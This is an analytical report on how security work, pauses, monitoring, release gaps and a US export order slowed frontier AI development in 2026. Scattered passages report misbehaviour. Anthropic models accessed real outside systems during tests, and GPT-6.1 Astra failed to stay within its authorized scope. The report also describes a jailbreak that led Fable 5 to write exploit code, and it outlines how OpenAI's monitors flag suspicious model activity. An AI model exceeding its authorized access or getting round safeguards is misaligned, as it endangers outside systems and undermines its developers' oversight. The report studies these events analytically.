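Nearly everything known about frontier AI research lost to security comes from the developers themselves, whereas outside researchers could count papers and patents in the historical cases. The developers said little about such losses until the summer of 2026, when OpenAI stopped several kinds of research after the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic later postponed the training of its next model.

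The halts affected two stages of training. In pre-training, a new model learns from a huge body of text and other data. In reinforcement learning (RL), it then attempts tasks such as repairing a program, and the training strengthens the behavior that scored well. A model in RL may run code and use tools while it learns, so a developer worried about what its models might do has most reason to stop RL. A developer worried about theft wants its defenses ready before pre-training produces weights worth stealing.

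### OpenAI from July to September 2026

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed the affected experiments, tests and training jobs one at a time. Some resumed under new controls, while others needed changes first.

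OpenAI also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Engineers used the time to strengthen the research environments, attack them to find weaknesses, and extend model monitoring.

On August 7 OpenAI found a second reason to hold back. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra, which had played no part in the attack, might have reached the "Critical" level in its policy on dangerous capabilities. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter requirements, which included isolated test environments and better encryption of the weights. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development of Astra would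 slow until the right safeguards were in place, as the company's policy required. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may have been the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

On August 18, a significant number of jobs were still waiting for engineers to move them to the new environments. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned RL run while it tested its safeguards and looked for more evidence that the model was aligned, meaning it behaves as its developers intend. The run restarted on August 28. On September 1, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

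The length of the hold on the largest run is uncertain because OpenAI did not say when the hold began. It lasted at least ten days, from August 18 to August 28, and at least four weeks if it began with the other halts in July. It is also unclear whether the run had started before the hold. OpenAI called the run "planned" in August, which suggests it had not, but wrote in September that it had "restarted" the run. If the run had not started, other things might also have been delaying it.

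OpenAI said in August that securing its research environments had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". This is unusually direct evidence that security can slow research as well as release. But the company did not say how long the delays lasted, and the only complete halt with a published length lasted two weeks. Its accounts end on September 1, so they do not cover any later pause.

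OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work in the move to the new environments, which may have offset some of the extra burden that strict security can place on safety research.

### The price of monitoring

The pauses ended, but the new monitoring continued. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it writes. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine what the model did and, where possible, its reasoning. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the inference being monitored. RL needs a great deal of inference (running the model) because the model must make each attempt before it can be trained on the result.

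In the delay formula, c is therefore 0.20, and f is the share of research computing used for monitored inference. OpenAI did not publish that share, so the table gives the delay for three possible values.

| Share of research computing under monitoring | Delay if computing grows fivefold a year | Delay if computing doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11 days | 26 days |
| 50% | 22 days | 50 days |
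| 100% | 41 days | 96 days |

The two-week pause was far more visible than the constant overhead that monitoring adds on chips, but the overhead may have set OpenAI back by about as much. If half of the computing is monitored and the supply of computing grows fivefold a year, monitoring causes a longer delay than the pause did. Like the pause, monitoring causes a one-off delay, as long as the overhead stays at 20%.

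The changes made that summer caused less delay than the table gives for monitoring as a whole, because OpenAI already monitored its coding agents and frontier RL runs before then. Afterwards it extended monitoring to all RL training and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which preceded Astra. From August 7 it also monitored every other use of Astra with tools. OpenAI added that the overhead varies a great deal between jobs, so the figure for any one job may be far from 20%.

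Monitoring also takes staff time. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If one such alarm a day stopped a training run for an hour, a run that needed 90 days of working time would take nearly 94. OpenAI did not report how often alarms stop work.

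The company expects that AI models will soon do most security work. That would move some of the burden from staff to chips, where it usually causes less delay.

### Anthropic's summer pauses and its late start to training

When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

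Two months later, Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it had itself halted some work. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported that four Anthropic models had accessed real outside systems during tests. The company then suspended certain cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, in which models practice tasks. NDTV did not say how long either measure lasted.

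Suspending an evaluation delays development only if someone needs the result before continuing. Pausing an RL environment can directly hold back a skill, because it removes practice material from training. If the riskiest environments were those that taught hacking, the models' progress in hacking would have slowed most, while their progress in areas such as mathematics continued.

Anthropic also disclosed in the prospectus that it had delayed pre-training a new frontier model by more than a month, which it said was to protect weights and intellectual property from theft. Of the halts either company has reported, this one came closest to being caused by security alone.

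On November 30 Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks, moving the start of pre-training from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an article in a newsletter skeptical of AI companies, identifies this as the delay in the October prospectus. That seems right, but the explanation had changed, and Amodei now gave two purposes, protecting the weights and improving alignment. Only the first is a security purpose, and outsiders can't tell whether the alignment work would have taken six weeks on its own.

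According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, no security incident or credible suspicion of one prompted the decision to delay. This makes it a better example of a company accepting delay before it was forced to than OpenAI's pause, although Anthropic had dealt with its own incidents only months earlier. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

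The six-week delay applied to a model that Anthropic had not begun to pre-train. A separate pause in releasing finished models had no announced length and was to last until the company's detectors of misuse improved. Some press reports confused the two. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, wrote as if customers would wait six more weeks for a model that already existed. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, led with the release pause. Business Today distinguished between the two and added that smaller-scale internal research would continue during the training delay.

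Johnson quoted a passage by Amodei about a third kind of delay. Anthropic had postponed full internal deployment of a frontier model, limiting its use while the company continued testing and improved its monitoring and controls. Such a limit can slow research on the next model, but in that passage Amodei did not name the model or say how much work staff had to do without it.

### How much six weeks matters

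Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial". The Associated Press, in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported his reasoning that only a few months usually separate the top American developers and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six to 12 months. If rivals kept working at full speed, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, or about an eighth to a quarter of a six- to 12-month lead over Chinese developers.

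The delay in finishing the model may be shorter than the delay in starting it, because Anthropic keeps acquiring chips while it waits. If its supply grew fivefold a year, it would have 20% more computing power after six weeks. A run that would have taken 90 days with the November supply would then take 75, and would finish 27 days late instead of 42. This assumes that Anthropic can add the new chips to the run and doesn't use them to train a larger model instead. Researchers can also use the wait to improve the training recipe through small experiments.

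The new security measures could offset part of that gain. Anthropic has set up highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and these may be slower or harder to expand than ordinary clusters. The company published no measurement of its speed. Pre-training had not begun by the end of November, so the company could not yet have measured the effect on this run.

### Staff, clusters and a two-week wait

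Anthropic also made changes that could slow research after pre-training begins. It had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from its RL, pre-training and inference teams, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. By the end of November it was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders.

The effect of the transfers depends on how many people kept working on capabilities, which Anthropic did not say. If the transfers removed a tenth of the capabilities staff and research slowed in proportion, a milestone 24 months away would arrive 81 days late, almost twice the six-week delay reported in headlines. The delay could be longer because senior leaders are hard to replace, or shorter if Claude took over some of their teams' work or if people returned once the new defenses were ready. Only the transfers to security and containment count as security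 overhead, and Anthropic did not say how many employees went to alignment instead.

As part of its plans for the clusters, Anthropic also wants to move more of its research into similar secure environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. That could disrupt daily research more than guarding the weights alone. Anthropic is also replacing software from outside suppliers with its own, as RAND recommends at SL5 for any supplier that isn't extremely reliable. Claude speeds up that work, which would once have taken years of programming and may now take much less time.

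These projects leave the remaining security staff with a lot of work. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and Amodei said the number was typical of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry. Some of those repairs must have interrupted other work, though many may have taken only minutes. Before using important algorithmic advances in training, Anthropic now also assesses them for safety and for how easily people can monitor the resulting model. Such reviews can delay every important new idea, and the delay grows if ideas arrive faster than the reviewers can handle them.

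Anthropic will also experiment with a 14-day wait after it trains any model that advances the frontier. During that time, its researchers may not use the new model to make future models more capable, but they may use it for security, alignment and other safety work once the company clears it for internal use.

A 14-day wait delays research by less than 14 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would have made their work 10% faster, they could have done the same work in 12.7 days, so they would lose 1.3 days. If it would have made them 50% faster, they would lose 4.7 days. They would lose less if the company needed part of the two weeks to test the model before letting anyone use it.

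The loss recurs with every frontier model, so a company releasing four a year would lose 5 to 19 days annually under these assumptions. Amodei wants a law requiring all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days after a large advance. If a model made research 50% faster, a 90-day wait would set a company back 30 days each time. The wait is meant to give people time to examine a model before it helps build its successor, so the delay would be deliberate and would not count as security overhead.

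### What stopped and what carried on

The table covers the measures that held back training or research. Both companies kept other research going throughout.

| Measure | What stopped | How long | Stated motive | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Frontier models in research clusters with code execution or internet tools | Restored step by step; no dates published | Containment after the Hugging Face attack | Work without these tools |
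| OpenAI, summer | RL training of the latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks | Stronger isolation, monitoring and alignment | Training outside the pause |
| OpenAI, from August 7 | Astra work that fell short of new security requirements | Partly still in force on August 18 | Astra's possible hacking ability | Astra work that met the requirements |
| OpenAI, until August 28 | Largest RL run | At least ten days | Tests of safeguards and evidence of alignment | Smaller-scale training and evaluations |
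| Anthropic, summer | Certain cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk RL environments | No length reported | Models' access to outside systems during tests | Other evaluations and RL environments |
| Anthropic, date not given | Full internal deployment of one model | No length reported | Further testing, monitoring and controls | Limited use of the model |
| Anthropic, from November | Pre-training of the next model | At least six weeks | Protection of weights, and alignment | Smaller-scale research |
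| Anthropic, announced in November | Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research | 14 days per model, as an experiment | Time to examine the model before it helps build the next | Security, alignment and other safety research |

These delays can't simply be added together, because several of OpenAI's overlapped. A team whose Astra experiments had stopped on August 7 would have lost no more time when another rule also covered them. A halt to one job also may not have delayed the next model if that model was waiting for something else. Halts to the largest runs are the most likely to have delayed a future model, because the biggest gains often depend on those runs and smaller experiments can't fully replace them.

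In most rows the motives are mixed. Both companies' containment measures count as security overhead, but waiting for better alignment does not. OpenAI's two-week pause and its hold on the largest run were for both containment and alignment. Counting all of that time as security delay would overstate the delay, while counting only the protection of weights would leave out most of what OpenAI did.

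Hardly any of the halts are good evidence of what working permanently under SL4 or SL5 would be like. The companies were introducing protections quickly, partly in response to events, and had to rebuild systems that were already in use. That delay happens once, and work can then resume at close to its old speed. Monitoring, access rules and work on restricted clusters are the lasting burden, and OpenAI's 20% is the only published figure for any part of it.

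### How much the companies' word is worth

Developers know better than anyone what they stopped, and both have admitted to delays that could worry investors and customers. But they also choose what to disclose. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will be able to see pre-training start in January. It still believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The delay is therefore fairly well established, but the evidence for its length is Anthropic's account of its own plans.

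Each company also described its caution differently to different audiences. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the prospectus as playing down how much the company would sacrifice for safety and saying it would not slow down alone. Five weeks later, Amodei presented the training delay and the 14-day wait as voluntary steps Anthropic was taking alone. OpenAI's spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra's release was some weeks late because "everything was paused" after the attack and because of extra safety work. OpenAI's written account refers only to "certain frontier training". The written account is probably more accurate because it specifies what stopped and when it resumed.

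WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the delay was announced. But Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day because it was joining several global indexes, so the rise is weak evidence of how much delay investors expected.

Independent evaluators could check some of this. Anthropic has let METR and other organizations place evaluators inside the company with what it calls employee-like access, and these evaluators could in principle compare planned dates with actual ones. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that the companies have not fully kept their promises of such access, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its study of the company's pace. These limits make it harder to measure how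 much secrecy slows research.

The six weeks may reflect a choice about pace as well as the time that the security work required, because Anthropic now wants to slow down even when security work doesn't require it. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to improve its models' capabilities less quickly so that work on the risks could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still rejected a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but repeated that companies had to slow down. A company with that aim may let a security project hold up training when it could have done both at the same time.

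Neither company has published an estimate of what would have happened without the delays. It would help to compare the planned and actual finishing dates of a large training run, or a research team's output before and after it moved to a restricted cluster. The whole company's speed wouldn't show the effect of the delays, because other factors affect it much more. METR estimated that by the autumn of 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. That range is too wide to detect a 10% slowdown from security.

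## Release and publication records

A pause in training becomes public only if the company reports it, but anyone can see when a model goes on sale. The release gap is the time between a model's first internal use and its general release. Outsiders need both dates to measure it, and companies seldom publish the first.

### From internal use to general release

Two of the longest known gaps are from the early days of chatbots. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an on-stage interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that Anthropic had held back its first Claude model for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe such a new technology was and didn't want to start a race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT to the public, and the race began without Anthropic. Amodei thought the wait had cost his company real business.

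OpenAI took about as long to release GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022 and came out in March 2023. OpenAI said it had spent six of those months on alignment, which made the model more accurate as well as more likely to refuse dangerous requests. Much of the gap was therefore ordinary product development. The release date is also inexact, since Microsoft later confirmed that its Bing search engine had already been running on GPT-4 for several weeks.

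Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model and its tests, gives one of the few exact dates for internal use. Staff throughout the company could use an early version from February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour delay while Anthropic checked whether the model might damage internal systems. It had not done this with any earlier model. On April 7, 42 days after internal use began, Anthropic gave access to selected organizations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. It delayed general release indefinitely, mainly because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers by itself. Anthropic's safety policy did not require that decision.

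In June Anthropic released a new model in two forms. It made Claude Fable 5 available for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which lacks those safeguards, only to a few trusted partners. Anthropic published Fable 5's system card on June 9, 105 days after the first internal use of Mythos Preview. Ordinary customers waited roughly that long for a model of this class, and they still didn't have access to the hacking ability. The 105-day figure compares two different models.

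For most models, the best available date is when an outside tester first got access. The blogger miclchen collected such dates in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* with an AI model's help and spot-checked the results. The table uses that list for five models and company statements for the other two. A model must exist before anyone can test it, so most of the gaps are minimums.

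| Model | Earliest known use or test | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Early March 2024, outside testing | May 13, 2024 | At least 2.5 months |
| GPT-5 | July 10, 2025, outside testing | August 7, 2025 | At least 28 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 22, 2025, outside testing | September 29, 2025 | At least 7 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 13, 2025, outside testing | November 24, 2025 | At least 11 days |
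| Claude Opus 4.6 | January 24, 2026, outside testing | February 5, 2026 | At least 12 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026, internal use | April 7, 2026, selected users only | 42 days to restricted release |
| GPT-6 Astra | August 7, 2026, internal work already under way | From September 3, 2026, with limits on hacking | At least 27 days |

The table can't show whether gaps have grown. A gap listed as at least seven days could really have been three months, and Delaney and Acharya (2025) say in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside the company before release. Some of the early versions were also still in training, so not all of the time before release was spent waiting.

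### Models without dates

Unreleased models distort the record further because most never appear in it, so a study that counted only released models would miss the longest delays. Suppose a company releases one model after one month and another after two, and is still holding a third after eight. The average gap is 1.5 months for the released models, but already 3.7 months and rising for all three.

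There may be many such models. Delaney and Acharya mention that in July 2025 a US government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal language models. Most were probably variants or experiments the company never intended to sell, so they should not all count as delayed products. But without the leak, outsiders would not have known how many there were.

The law does not reliably fill this gap in the record. Kwon and Casper (2026) examined frontier AI rules that governments enacted or proposed in 2025. Some apply only to models released outside the company, and others exempt research without making clear where research ends and everyday internal use begins. According to Scripps News, Amodei now wants mandatory risk assessments to cover internal models too. If such a law required companies to report when internal use began, researchers could measure release gaps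 without relying on leaks.

Researchers can already compare public dates with each other. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report by the research organization GovAI, uses a list of 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026 to study why some reached Europe late or not at all. Such a list can show that European customers waited longer than American ones, but not how much earlier the developer's own staff had access.

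### Restricted, shelved and paused releases

OpenAI said on September 1 that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over the previous several weeks while it strengthened protections against cyber misuse and unauthorized actions by the model. When the rollout began, a small group of testers got the advanced hacking abilities, while other customers got a model that refuses such work. OpenAI planned to extend the abilities to more defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue.

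In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not publish Astra's score from before the delay, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the extra weeks. Some of it may have come from training methods that OpenAI would have used anyway.

OpenAI did not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October as planned. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the halt to September 28 and attributes it to safety concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report, wrote that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorized behavior. Only the part of this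 delay spent on containment would count as security overhead.

A shelved model, unlike a postponed one, has no new release date. If OpenAI later releases an improved model under another name, the record will show no delay for that model and no release gap for GPT-6.1 Astra, even though customers will have waited longer for the improvement.

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30 with restricted initial access. That restriction alone doesn't show a security motive, since a company may start with a few customers because it is short of chips. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a republished commentary critical of Amodei, says that Google rolled out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, so Google did not hold back the whole family for long.

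Anthropic went further in the autumn and paused the general release of new frontier models. In the passage of his November essay that Johnson quotes, Amodei gives misuse as the reason and says that Anthropic's classifiers, the programs that look for dangerous requests, were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. He said the pause had pushed back some launches and called the delays costly, but he did not say when it began or how many models were delayed. Scripps News adds that Anthropic had continued to release models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable. Those releases may have come before the pause or may not have counted as new frontier models, so they don't contradict Amodei, but they suggest that customers had not yet gone long without a new release.

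The pause is meant to prevent misuse, so it is not security overhead, but it could still be expensive for Anthropic. If a new model would have brought in an extra $500 million a month, a two-month wait would cost $1 billion in sales, much of which might otherwise have paid for chips.

### Shorter tests and frequent launches

Some evidence suggests that companies are rushing models out rather than holding them back. In July 2026, a week after the attack on Hugging Face became public, some outside testers said they were getting far less time with new models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* also reported that testers often shared a single connection to a model, with a usage cap, which further limited the testing they could do.

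Dates collected by miclchen show short tests well before 2026. METR had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, a week with GPT-4.5 in early 2025, and three weeks with GPT-5 that summer. In early 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to give a formal assessment of that model because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop. The times vary too much between models and testers to establish a steady decline, and the list covers only tests whose length was published. But the testers' complaint is credible, and nearly all of these tests were shorter than the 20 working days that the European Union's code of practice describes as appropriate for most serious risks.

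A release gap can be long even when outside testing is short, because a company might use a model internally for three months and invite testers only in the last week. Short tests show that the companies did not hold models back to give outsiders enough time, so outside testing is less likely to account for much of any gap. Meeting the European standard would delay release by about three weeks for a model that now gets one week of testing, but it would not lengthen development unless the company also stopped its own work.

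Some evaluators told Axios they want to test models during training, because a capable model can do harm before anyone outside the company uses it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. If training had to wait for the results, testing would delay development as well as release.

Releases also came quickly in the second half of 2026. After Fable 5 in June, Anthropic released Opus 5 in late July, Fable 5.1 on September 1 and Opus 5.5 on September 22, at intervals of three to seven weeks. The 375 releases in the GovAI report average about one every eight days across four companies, though many of those models were far below the frontier.

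However, a company can release models frequently even if it holds each one for a long time before release. If it finishes a model every month and holds each for three months, customers still get a new model every month, but one that is three months old. Releases become less frequent only while the holding time is growing. If the hold lengthened from one month to three over a series of 12 monthly models, the last would arrive two months later than if the hold had stayed at one month, and the average interval between releases would rise from 30 days to about 36. An outsider could easily miss such a change, because companies release models irregularly anyway.

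### What a withheld model does for its developer

A company can use a withheld model to write code, run experiments and prepare training data for its successor. Delaney and Acharya argue that this gives developers a reason to withhold their best systems, because selling them would give competitors the same help. They cite Google's internal coding assistant, "Gemini for Google", which the company trained on its private data and did not offer to customers. They also mention an OpenAI model that performed at gold-medal level in the world's leading mathematics competition in summer 2025 and that OpenAI did not plan to release for months.

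Withholding a model does not in itself make the developer's researchers faster, since they could use the model just as well if customers had it too. The developer may gain in two other ways, the first of which is by keeping more computing power for research. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips for research and 40% to serve customers, and releasing a popular new model would raise the customers' share to 50%. By withholding the model, the company would have 20% more computing power for research than if it had released it. If its supply of computing power grows fivefold a year, that 20% equals a one-off gain of 41 days of growth.

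The second gain is relative to competitors. If a rival's researchers would have worked 10% faster with the new model, they lose about 18 days of progress over a six-month wait. A leading rival with an equally good model of its own would lose nothing. The loss would fall mainly on universities and small companies, which depend on models they can buy. A withheld model is also much harder for competitors to distill.

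By waiting, the company also loses revenue and experience with real users. In the CFR interview, Amodei said that developers don't truly know what a model can do until a million people have used it. The lost revenue can also cancel the gain in computing. If it cut yearly chip growth from fivefold to 4.5-fold, the drop considered earlier, a milestone 24 months away would be delayed by about 50 days, more than the 41 days gained. A short wait is therefore more likely to help the developer's research than a long one, unless investors replace the lost revenue.

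We have little evidence of how much withheld models have accelerated research. In April 2026 Anthropic said that Mythos Preview's abilities had risen faster than its earlier trend, but attributed this to factors other than help from AI. It judged that the model could not compress two years of AI progress into one, though it was less confident of this than for any earlier model. That threshold is a doubling of the pace, so a 20% or even 50% acceleration would have fallen below it. By September Amodei was writing that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer. Anthropic and OpenAI began restricting their strongest models in the same months, which evidently did not prevent the acceleration he described, though it need not have caused it.

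Anthropic plans to keep each new frontier model out of capabilities research for 14 days. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei regards this as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself. A rule that covered only release would not restrict the use of models in capabilities research.

### Research that companies no longer publish

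Companies also withhold the methods behind their models. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons. In 2017, Bostrom thought that most important AI research was already public.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about a model's data, computing power, risks and use. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The 2025 edition changed some of the questions and added companies, so part of the fall may reflect a harder test or a different group of companies. The index also counts many facts that would not help anyone build a better model, such as how customers use it. A lower score therefore shows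 less openness to the public, but it doesn't measure how much this slowed other developers.

Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Some of their reasons for this have nothing to do with foreign spies. A good dataset is a commercial advantage, and a detailed list of sources could help authors and publishers who are suing over copyright.

Google DeepMind's publication rules are closer to the secrecy that would slow other researchers. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the laboratory had made it harder to publish and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Current and former researchers said the aim was to protect Google's competitive position. Google said its teams could still publish. The laboratory's own researchers kept access to the results, so the direct harm to Google was limited to time spent on approvals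 and perhaps the loss of some people who wanted to publish.

If Google DeepMind publishes a steady stream of ideas, each six months late, outsiders stay six months behind where they would have been but progress at the same rate. The delay grows if the two groups build on each other's work. For example, an idea from Google DeepMind might lead to an improvement at a university, which leads to another idea at Google DeepMind. If the company embargoes both of its ideas for six months, the university gets the second one a year late. The delay is also much longer for a paper that the company never publishes, unless someone else makes the same discovery.

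Companies have also begun to hide part of what their models write. A reasoning model works through a problem in a long text, its reasoning trace, before it answers. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the trace and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. A trace is useful to imitators because it shows the steps as well as the result. DeepSeek demonstrated this in January 2025, when it greatly improved smaller models' mathematics by training them on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own reasoning model, R1. Hiding the trace slows imitators and outside researchers who want to study how the model reasons, but it doesn't slow the developer's research, because its own staff can still read the trace.

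Anthropic has blocked one kind of copying, distillation, more directly. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 does not respond to prompts related to distillation, security, biology or chemistry. The restrictions therefore protect Anthropic from imitators as well as the public from weapons and hacking.

Meta moved from open releases to a mix of open and closed ones. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended releasing the weights of the company's Llama models partly on security grounds. He argued that capable states would probably steal closed models anyway, so secrecy would mainly disadvantage everyone else. Meta also did not depend on selling access to models. A year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it made open. Muse Spark, which succeeded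 Llama 4 in April 2026, was closed, though Meta released the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer, in August. Safety was the stated reason for caution, but Meta had by then invested heavily in AI and had more to gain from keeping a good model to itself.

Outsiders who had built on Llama could turn to other open models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that from January 2026 the best models with public weights trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Meta's policy change therefore probably did little to delay access to good open models. But Epoch AI compared only released models. If the leading companies were holding back models three months ahead of their released ones, open models would trail the best closed models by about seven months.

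### Commercial secrets and national security

Who gets access often shows a company's motive better than its announcements do. A company protecting its business would try to exclude competitors at home and abroad, but would sell to a foreign bank. One protecting national security would exclude hostile states but let trusted defenders in. By that test, the restricted release of Mythos Preview was mainly about security, since the model went to organizations that look after important software. The terms also helped Anthropic commercially, because they kept partners from using the model for their own AI research. Google DeepMind's embargo looks commercial, since American competitors have to wait as long as Chinese ones. OpenAI says it hides its models' reasoning traces for commercial reasons.

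The same test can't settle cases in which a company withholds a model from nearly everyone, because an unreleased model is equally unavailable to a rival and to a foreign army. The company may also have reasons it doesn't disclose. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported rumors in late November that Anthropic had found ways to use AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed the rumors, and some experts thought the claims were exaggerated or mistaken. A company that did make such a discovery would have a strong national-security reason to withhold a model and an equally strong reason not to explain why.

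A commercial secret can become a government concern without any change in how the company guards it. In 2024, OpenAI hid o1's reasoning to protect its competitive advantage. Two years later, American security agencies were warning that Chinese companies were copying frontier models through distillation. Hiding the reasoning now serves both commercial and security purposes, so OpenAI might not feel free to reveal it even if it stopped worrying about competitors.

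## Government interventions in who may use a model

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using two frontier models that were already available, and asked OpenAI to offer its next model only to approved customers at first. China also controls AI companies, mostly by other means.

### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Within days the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

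At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* relayed Bloomberg's account of the letter. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

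Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. It explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. More time would not have made this easy, because many requests come from software that a customer has connected to a model (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). A foreign employee may therefore use the model without logging in to it. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available.

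Anthropic complied but objected the same evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic said the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could also find them. It argued that if the government withdrew every model with such a weakness, new releases by all frontier developers would essentially stop. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

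### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use to privately tell a single company that it needs a license for an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out his two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia will benefit.

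Under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, which is how the order could apply to Anthropic's own staff. The rules do not treat permanent residents as foreign, so employees with green cards were probably unaffected, while those on temporary visas lost access.

It is much less clear that a customer who uses a model receives any technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights, the design or the source code. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS concluded that remote use of software is not an export. A bill before Congress would have given BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS didn't already have it.

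The government could reply that a foreign company can still copy a model's abilities through distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to recovering source code from a finished program, which is also possible with effort, yet the deemed export rules exclude finished programs. The comparison is fair as a reading of the rules, although distillation may be more dangerous in practice than recovering source code.

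The government had a stronger legal case for restricting employees who work directly with the weights, because the weights are the technology itself. If a court struck down only the restrictions on customers, the government might still be able to keep foreign researchers away from a model's weights, which would slow development more than restricting customers would.

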